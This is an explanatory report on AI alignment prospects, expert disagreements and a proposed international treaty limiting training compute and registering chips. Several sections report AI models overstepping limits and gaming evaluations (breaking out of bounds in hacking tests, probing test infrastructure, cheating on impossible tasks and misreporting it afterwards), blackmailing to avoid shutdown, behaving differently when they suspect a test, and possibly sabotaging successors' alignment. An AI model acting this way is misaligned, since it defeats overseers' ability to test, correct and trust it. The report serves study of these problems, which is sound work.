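# Alignment breakthroughs and international AI agreements: how likely they are and what would make an agreement hold

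## What alignment is, and what a breakthrough or an agreement could change

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all work on it, as do universities, charities and a few governments. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. An unexpected advance in alignment could improve the odds that advanced AI stays safe. So could an agreement between states to slow AI development or to put more effort into alignment research. People who follow the field closely disagree about how likely either is and how much good it would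 do.

### Getting the score without doing the task

AISI tests how well AI models can hack. Its staff hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, inside a simulated computer system and ask a model to find it by breaking in, for example by exploiting a security hole. Each task has rules about which machines and methods are allowed. The model scores by producing the flag, so a model that gets the flag some other way earns the score without showing that it can break in.

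AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how often this happens. Every model in the analysis sometimes went out of bounds without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer. One test was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model working on it wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service and tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less carefully built system.

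Training has the same weak point as testing. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a shortcut scores as well as doing the task properly, training strengthens the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models that hack rewards in training can go on to misbehave in quite different settings.

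The words "including when no one is checking" matter in the definition because checking is hard. When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it. AISI does not infer from this that the models intended to deceive, and it allows that some may have misunderstood the rules.

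### Alignment and capabilities

Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it is aligned. In the flag tests, the rate of honest success measures capability, while the rate of cheating gives some evidence about alignment. AISI found no clear trend for more capable models to cheat either more or less, and concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. The evidence comes from one family of tests, and the AI monitor that counted the cheating will have missed some. Even if more capable models cheat at the same rate, they may be more dangerous, because they may find shortcuts that do more harm and are harder to spot.

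Developers report capabilities and alignment separately. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model released with stricter and looser safeguards against misuse. At the launch, it passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had completed in a day a software migration that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, about the same as in Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model.

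### Where alignment stood in late 2026

The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes these as tests of keeping within an authorised scope and of reporting the actions taken during a task. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was less prone to break out of its sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach, in Anthropic's controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. But when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report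 on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The 96% makes the sandbox result harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test may behave better in it than it would at work, in which case the test understates the problem. But a model can consider the possibility without being sure of it, and can notice a test and behave no differently. Outsiders would need a measure of how much the suspicion changes behaviour. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing of the kind for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did examine the model's internals during its audits, and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Neither figure shows whether the models behaved better or worse as a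 result.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain.

### Two research efforts at once

Researchers are working both to make AI more capable and to align it. The common worry is that capabilities will reach a dangerous level (at date *C*) before alignment methods are good enough for systems of that level (at date *A*).

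People disagree about how capable AI must be to be dangerous. Many have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, though trouble could start well before that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be especially likely as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including hiding their actions.

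Compute and recursive self-improvement in particular bring *C* closer. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running AI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers have made models more capable partly by using far more of it. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. So far the loop is partial. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, perhaps as much as 3. If that is right, a year's research at the old pace would take a little over six months, or four months at the upper figure. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

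Current models mostly behave well, so it is less obvious why *A* might be far off. Hubinger thinks they are pretty well aligned but is still worried. A person can review what a current model did and correct anything that was wrong. Nobody can reliably do that with a system smarter than its overseers, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Trial and error depends on finding those faults, so it would no longer be reliable. Also, a model that behaves well because it has the right aims can pass exactly the same tests as one that behaves well because it expects to be watched.

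Hubinger worries most about training models on long-running tasks, such as managing a business for profit. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and a model that came to pursue these as its own goals would have an incentive to appear aligned until training ended. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. At the end of 2025, it was still Hubinger's greatest concern, and the field had hardly begun to encounter it in practice.

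Some researchers doubt that there is a gap to close. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, left the field believing that current methods will be good enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer contrasts their views with those of Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can infer about future models from success with today's.

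### What a breakthrough would change

In this report, an alignment breakthrough is a result that arrives well before most experts expected it and removes a main obstacle to aligning very capable systems. It would bring *A* forward and could leave *C* unchanged. One example would be a dependable way to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. Another would be a way to determine from a model's internal workings why it behaves well, which would help even with a model that detects it is being tested.

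A past surprise gives some idea of how this might go. In 2019 leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were debating whether anyone could ever get AI to understand human values. The most prominent systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, a process with no obvious place for values. Developers then turned to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of human text, and the models picked up a working grasp of what people mean by "helpful" or "harmful". Pretraining greatly reduced an obstacle that had looked serious, and it also made AI far more capable. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it, so the advance brought *A* closer without settling the matter, and it brought *C* closer too.

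### What an agreement would change

States could make three quite different kinds of agreement about AI, and public debate often runs them together.

An agreement to limit AI development delays *C*. It may be a halt, which bans development beyond a set limit until stated conditions are met, or pacing, which deliberately slows development of the most capable AI without stopping it. Proposals often state the limit in compute because FLOP, unlike danger, can be counted. The only direct effect of a limit is to gain time, so its value depends on how alignment researchers use that time. Hubinger says a race between developers might leave too little time at the end, even if AI systems could by then help with the hardest alignment problems.

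An agreement to fund or share alignment research brings *A* forward without affecting capabilities research. Small agreements of this kind already exist. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on methods of testing AI and to share research findings. In June, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. Neither is nearly large enough to move *A* by years.

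The effect of an agreement to restrict research is harder to predict, because some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Hubinger wants to study the dangers of training models to pursue goals over long periods by deliberately producing those dangers in small test models. A developer would use the same kind of training to build a more capable agent, so a ban broad enough to stop the developer could also stop the experiment.

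As an invented example, if *C* were three years away and *A* five, the world would spend two years with dangerous systems it could not align. A two-year halt would close the gap if alignment research kept its pace during the halt. Doubling the pace of alignment research would also close it, by bringing *A* down to two and a half years. A research ban that delayed capabilities by one year and alignment by two would widen the gap to three years. Real dates are far less certain, and progress on alignment depends partly on progress in capabilities, because alignment researchers learn much of what they know from the newest models. Estimates of how much extra time would reduce risk therefore vary. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, believes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could together bring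 the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

### Treaties, political commitments and pledges

Any of these agreements can be more or less binding. A treaty creates a duty under international law for each state that joins it. A state that breaks it gives the others legal grounds to respond, though no international police force will make it comply. Treaties bind states, but companies train most of the leading models, so a government that accepts a limit will usually need a domestic law to impose it on them. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. Joint statements like the British and German one are normally political commitments, and a government that goes back on one damages its reputation and loses goodwill. A voluntary company pledge is weaker still, because the company writes it, interprets it and can withdraw it. A vague treaty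 may nevertheless restrain a state less than a precise political commitment that others can verify.

No outside rule required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra; the company was applying its own standard. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for the decision but objects that it should not have been OpenAI's to make. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors could use the delay to get ahead. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Jackson observes that everyone else then had to take the company's word for it.

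## Sudden discovery, steady progress or neither: three views of how alignment could be solved

Some people think there is a serious possibility that a surprise discovery will solve alignment. Others expect the solution to come from many small gains, and a third group doubts that either will arrive in time. These groups disagree partly about how big a problem alignment is.

### How big the job is

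Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five levels called trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Making steam engines safe took a long run of ordinary engineering and some new physics. Apollo took a vast and expensive effort towards a clear goal. P versus NP is an open mathematical problem, which asks roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Solving it may require a new idea. Olah also sketched how different groups distribute probability along the scale. Anthropic's curve peaks somewhere between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible.

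Hubinger's view is close to that curve. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can see, the job is no harder than building the steam engine and they should manage it. But Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, because developers have not yet had to oversee anything smarter than themselves. A problem as hard as P versus NP seems less likely to Hubinger, though alignment could come close to that.

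Roger Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, compares alignment with steam engine safety and rocketry by counting person-years of work, mostly using rough estimates from chatbots. Steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of Apollo. Alignment has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 since 2001, with 10,000 as a middle figure. Steam engine safety reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when the job was nearly done. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when American engineers had recently finished test-firing captured German V-2s. Dearnaley judges that alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry was, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. If that is right and the work done so far is 10,000 person-years, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000.

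That guess is rough, because the chatbots' totals for alignment differed several-fold and the share already done is Dearnaley's own reading of recent progress. Dearnaley also assumes that the first superintelligent systems will be built on language models or at least able to consult one. The method counts every person-year equally, which would be a mistake if alignment resembles P versus NP. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on that problem, far less than engineers spent on steam safety. More labour might not help much with such a problem, because few people are equipped to look for the missing idea. Dearnaley doubts that alignment is like this, since safety in fields such as aviation mostly came from adding one precaution after another, but cannot rule it out.

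People's place on the scale also affects what they think of the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its approach, while things look grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problems are much harder than that.

### A surprise is a serious possibility

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that people have often badly underestimated the growth of scientific knowledge. A few years before the first aeroplanes, Lord Kelvin would have called almost any other problem easier than flight. Ngo thinks Einstein would have said much the same about nuclear energy, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich about feeding the world. Ngo concludes that nobody is in a position to know that alignment is harder than building capable AI, though he doesn't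 infer that alignment is easy.

Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, has used cases like this to argue that very capable AI could arrive with little warning. The same reasoning applies to alignment. Researchers stuck on a problem feel much the same whether the answer is one year away or thirty, so their pessimism is weak evidence that the answer is far off. But these examples are all successes that somebody picked out afterwards, so they don't show how often science advances suddenly.

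The field is also young, and for most of its history it was tiny. In the early 2010s, perhaps five people worked full-time on the technical side. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. A field that small will have left a lot untried. AI now does some of the research too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, as measured by public benchmarks, without making the models less capable.

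More labour may not produce more discoveries, though. As the field grew in the early 2020s, some of its older members complained that newcomers were crowding into research programmes that were five or more years old. Twenty good researchers may do better than thousands on a problem that people do not yet know how to state properly. This objection is weaker if alignment mostly needs experiments, which are easier to divide among many researchers than the search for new ideas. Ngo thinks experiments are essential, and compares solving alignment without them to asking medieval theologians for the correct theory of physics.

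A sudden discovery might come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. But two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain fully how a model works. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that should produce benefits within about 18 months.

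A complete explanation of a large model is less likely to appear soon if fewer people are looking for one. Still, Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than about the goal being hopeless. Anthropic needs to investigate real misbehaviour now, and its newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. This practical work might also lead to unexpected discoveries.

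An unexpected discovery could also make AI more capable, as pretraining did. Finding an alignment method too early does no harm, but developing dangerous capabilities too early might be fatal. So even if Ngo is right about unpredictability, it is not much comfort in itself.

### Many small gains

Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects no breakthrough and thinks the world doesn't need one. The central argument, quoted in Transformer, is that developers can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because they learn from their mistakes. This works only if no single new model gains enough power to make a failure permanent. Garriga-Alonso thinks this condition is very likely to hold, because new models need a lot of capital, improve rather slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly. Each aligned model can then help supervise the next, which will be less capable than its supervisor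 for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and keep them.

In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that current models already try to do what people want. In one experiment, the safety lab Apollo Research had a model play a stock trader under pressure to make money, and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip. But the rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the researchers changed the instructions to strongly discourage this, and rose to nearly 100% when they changed them to strongly encourage it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model had been guessing at what its managers wanted. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, which cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

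Commenters on the post reported worse experiences. One cited Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when told to report the problem instead. That is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

Hubinger agrees that a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world, and worries more about sabotage. Developers will probably use each model to help build its successor. A misaligned model could align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to that smarter model, so the critical failure would happen without people noticing. Hubinger says Anthropic still relies heavily on people reading what models did, and is nowhere near being able to leave supervision to the previous model. Even so, Hubinger gives each of the main routes to catastrophe a less than 50% chance.

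They also disagree about how far each model will be ahead of its supervisor. Hubinger expects the gap to keep widening because he thinks capabilities grow exponentially. Another researcher replied that this depends on the units used to measure capabilities. Ratings built from benchmark scores have risen in roughly a straight line, which suggests that the gap stays about the same. But the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially. It isn't clear which measure better predicts how hard the next model will be to oversee.

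Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is less confident than Garriga-Alonso but sees several partial solutions. His Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes three. Researchers might learn to read a model's internals well enough to catch it deceiving them. Karnofsky put the chance of this at about 50/50 if AI was less than a decade from transforming the world, and higher if there was more time. Developers might also use a deliberately limited AI to do alignment research, for example one whose aims extend only a few hours ahead. Or several AIs might criticise and supervise one another, so that people would only need to check basic facts.

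None of these has to work perfectly, and they can support each other. For example, a crude lie detector would make it safer to use one AI to check another. Karnofsky thinks they all look much better if companies move cautiously. AI without limits will probably be more useful in the end, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to drop the limits. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone confident that the overall odds of an AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%.

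Careful engineering may only need to work until AI can take over alignment research. Many fields, including medicine and computer chess, advance mostly through small improvements to separate parts, and an improvement to one part usually still works when another part is improved. If alignment is like that, researchers could keep using current methods until they have AI systems whose judgement they trust, then hand the research over to them. One defender of this idea thought that thorough work with current methods might reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligent AI to perhaps 25%. Critics reply that AI could produce alignment research that looks good but is wrong. They argue that to hand over safely, people would need to recognise bad research and be sure that the AI's successors would stay aligned, which would require solving most of the hard part themselves.

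*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that small gains can spread. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional office scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about the ethics of its actions, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

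The team then trained the model on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This also cut the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on a separate, broader audit. Training on imitations of the test worked less well outside it. Anthropic had used some of these imitations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. When they put a smaller model through reinforcement learning after similar training, the benefits lasted.

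Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards, and they worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Documents about misaligned AI made the model's behaviour worse in closely related tests, but most of the effect disappeared after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

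The two companies used different documents and different models, so both sets of results can be right. It seems that alignment training sometimes affects behavior far beyond what the training covered, and that nobody can yet predict when. This is a problem for anyone relying on small gains to add up, because they need to know which gains will still hold in the next model.

### Neither in time

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment nonprofit whose president is Nate Soares. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system could kill everyone. Researchers can fail and learn as often as they like below that level. But some faults will show up only above it, when nobody will be left to correct them.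 A method may also work on weaker systems only because they are too weak to defeat it.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect current training methods to leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happen to produce highly rated behaviour in training. They think an AI powerful enough to satisfy those drives would have no use for people. They believe their own alignment research failed and have found no new direction promising enough to focus on, so they want an international halt.

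Garriga-Alonso replies that today's models are not the ruthless optimisers that the pessimists expected. Hubinger has partly moved towards this view, and now puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. But Hubinger's main fear, about training on long-running tasks, is still largely untested.

Many layers of protection could ease the worry about a single critical try if they fail independently, because a dangerous model would have to get through all of them. If five independent safeguards each missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 100,000 would get past all five. *Returning to ARC* questions whether the safeguards are independent. Most monitoring and control methods stop working when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after it is pointed out to them. All the methods may reach that point together, possibly before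 AI is broadly superhuman, and five safeguards would then be worth little more than one.

Some people don't think alignment is especially hard but still expect it to come too late. Dearnaley assumes superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away and thinks researchers will very likely not have solved alignment by then, so he wants the field to more than double its growth rate. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. According to Transformer, Russell thinks companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

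Yudkowsky allows for favourable surprises. In late 2021 he said that hard work alone did not seem to offer a way out, and that people could only hope for a "miracle", some development that broke the pessimistic model of the world, and prepare to use it. In 2022 he warned against betting on any particular one. Surprises sometimes help, he argued, but the one somebody is counting on probably won't occur. People who assume one lucky break tend to assume another, until they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist. He also expects most surprises to be bad, just as engineers who misunderstand something basic about rockets usually get an earlier explosion.

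Yudkowsky therefore suggested judging work by how much it improves the log odds of survival, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that humanity survives. Going from 50% to 67% adds one unit, and so does going from 1% to about 2%. On this measure, work can be well worth doing even when it will probably not be enough, and it leaves people better placed if a surprise comes. Yudkowsky called this approach "dying with dignity". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argues that the phrase is demotivating and proposes "playing to your outs", a card-game expression for when a losing player works out which draws could still win and plays to make the most of them.

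Some of MIRI's researchers were less gloomy than Yudkowsky. In an internal survey in 2021, five MIRI researchers estimated how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems did not do what people intended. Their estimates ranged from 66% to 98%.

### Questions of fact that divide them

Evidence could partly settle the disagreement over whether methods that work on today's models will still work on systems that nobody can check. Researchers can train faults into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know about the faults can find and fix them. They could also repeat experiments like those of Kutasov and colleagues on each new generation of models. Garriga-Alonso's case would be stronger if the gains kept carrying over, while gains that shrank as models became more capable would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

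It also matters whether safeguards fail separately or all at once, and whether developers would catch a misaligned model before it helped build its successor. Developers could test both by having one team use a model to sabotage research while another team tries to detect the sabotage. If the model could do this without being caught, there would be less reason to expect developers to learn from failures.

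Whether alignment needs a new idea is harder to find out, because nobody can describe the missing idea in advance. A long run of better scores would not settle the question if all the methods depended on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. Even if no new idea is needed, time could run out. The time available depends on the gap between the first AI that can do a large share of alignment research and the first AI that is dangerous if misaligned. Small gains could add up if the second comes several years after the first, but the two may turn out to be the same system.

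## The case for an international halt

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. They argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would be misaligned and would endanger every country, whichever one built it. If both claims are true, only a worldwide ban removes the danger.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has turned this argument into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the reasoning and then the treaty's full text.

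### The argument

Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in a model, called weights, and nobody can read the weights well enough to set the model's goals directly or to say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Models still hack rewards and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and users can still trick them into giving forbidden answers. Scher and colleagues regard these problems as far easier than aligning a superintelligence, so they doubt that developers will manage that in time. MIRI's research scientists expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to its publication *The Problem* (2024).

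A misaligned superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Cautious countries would also achieve little by stopping alone. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped while others continued, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

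Scher and colleagues reject several less drastic alternatives to a halt. Licensing AI developers would not be enough, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. Better defences would help against some dangers, but some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Waiting for clearer signs of danger is risky because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. AI might do the alignment research itself, but early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. Scher and colleagues accept that this last plan could work if companies became much more careful, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

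The argument depends most on the claim about present methods. If those methods would probably produce an aligned superintelligence, most of the argument fails. A rival country's aligned superintelligence could still be a serious threat, but the threat would come from the rival, and a worldwide ban would be only one possible response. Scher and colleagues defend the claim about present methods less than their other claims, offering some general reasons to expect trouble and leaving the full case to others.

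They also make a weaker claim that is easier to accept, which is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8% is not far below 10%, so the argument could persuade people who are fairly optimistic about alignment.

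But the weaker claim supports a weaker conclusion. If extinction were 90% likely, almost any halt would be worth trying. At 10%, the case for a halt depends on how much of the risk it would remove, what new risks it would create, and whether something less drastic could do nearly as well.

### Earlier proposals

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an earlier treaty on similar lines that would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. An international agency could have lifted the ban once there was "compelling evidence" that the agency could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. No government took up the draft. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI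 While We Still Can*, still urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed within weeks. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop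 superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The statement does not specify how a prohibition would work, which made it easier for such different people to sign. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a request for adequate safety measures. At a 2026 conference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented their own agreement as one form the prohibition could take. By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

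### Who would decide, and what they would limit

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most leading AI developers are there. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and could propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

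*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has a council of 15 instead. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, elected countries fill the other ten, and most decisions need only a majority. A council of two would be simpler to run, and it might be easier for the United States and China to join because no majority could overrule them. But other countries would have much less say.

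The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly apply that test to a model that does not exist yet, so the agreement sets practical limits on computation, measured in FLOP. It treats anyone who exceeds them without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

| Compute used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
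| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring during training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on large datasets. Any new training of a model that predates the agreement also counts as post-training. Governments could not stop people from using the many powerful models that are already free to download, but they could try to stop anyone from making those models much better.

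These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By then developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a level of training compute at which they expected models to be safe, with some margin for error.

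The margin shrinks as training methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given capability level has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would match one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2027 would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025. This is the main reason the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training.

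### An example

Suppose an American company wants to train a general-purpose chatbot with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. The run would take about six days on the company's 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Because the run falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the company needs permission.

Before training began, the Technical Body would have to receive the company's code, all its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both sides would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the company could make only small changes that the Technical Body had approved in advance. It would have to hand over copies of the partly trained model on request, and stop if the Technical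 Body saw worrying abilities or behaviour. The Technical Body could also test the finished model.

If the company spent the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP on improving a chatbot it already had, it would break the post-training limit. But it could train a new model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP without needing permission.

### Registering the chips

A limit on training would achieve little if people could train models in secret, so the agreement would also control chips. It would cover any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. They would record the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update each register at least every 90 days.

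Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay in place, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap how many chips factories made each year. Inspectors, cameras and national intelligence agencies would monitor for cheating.

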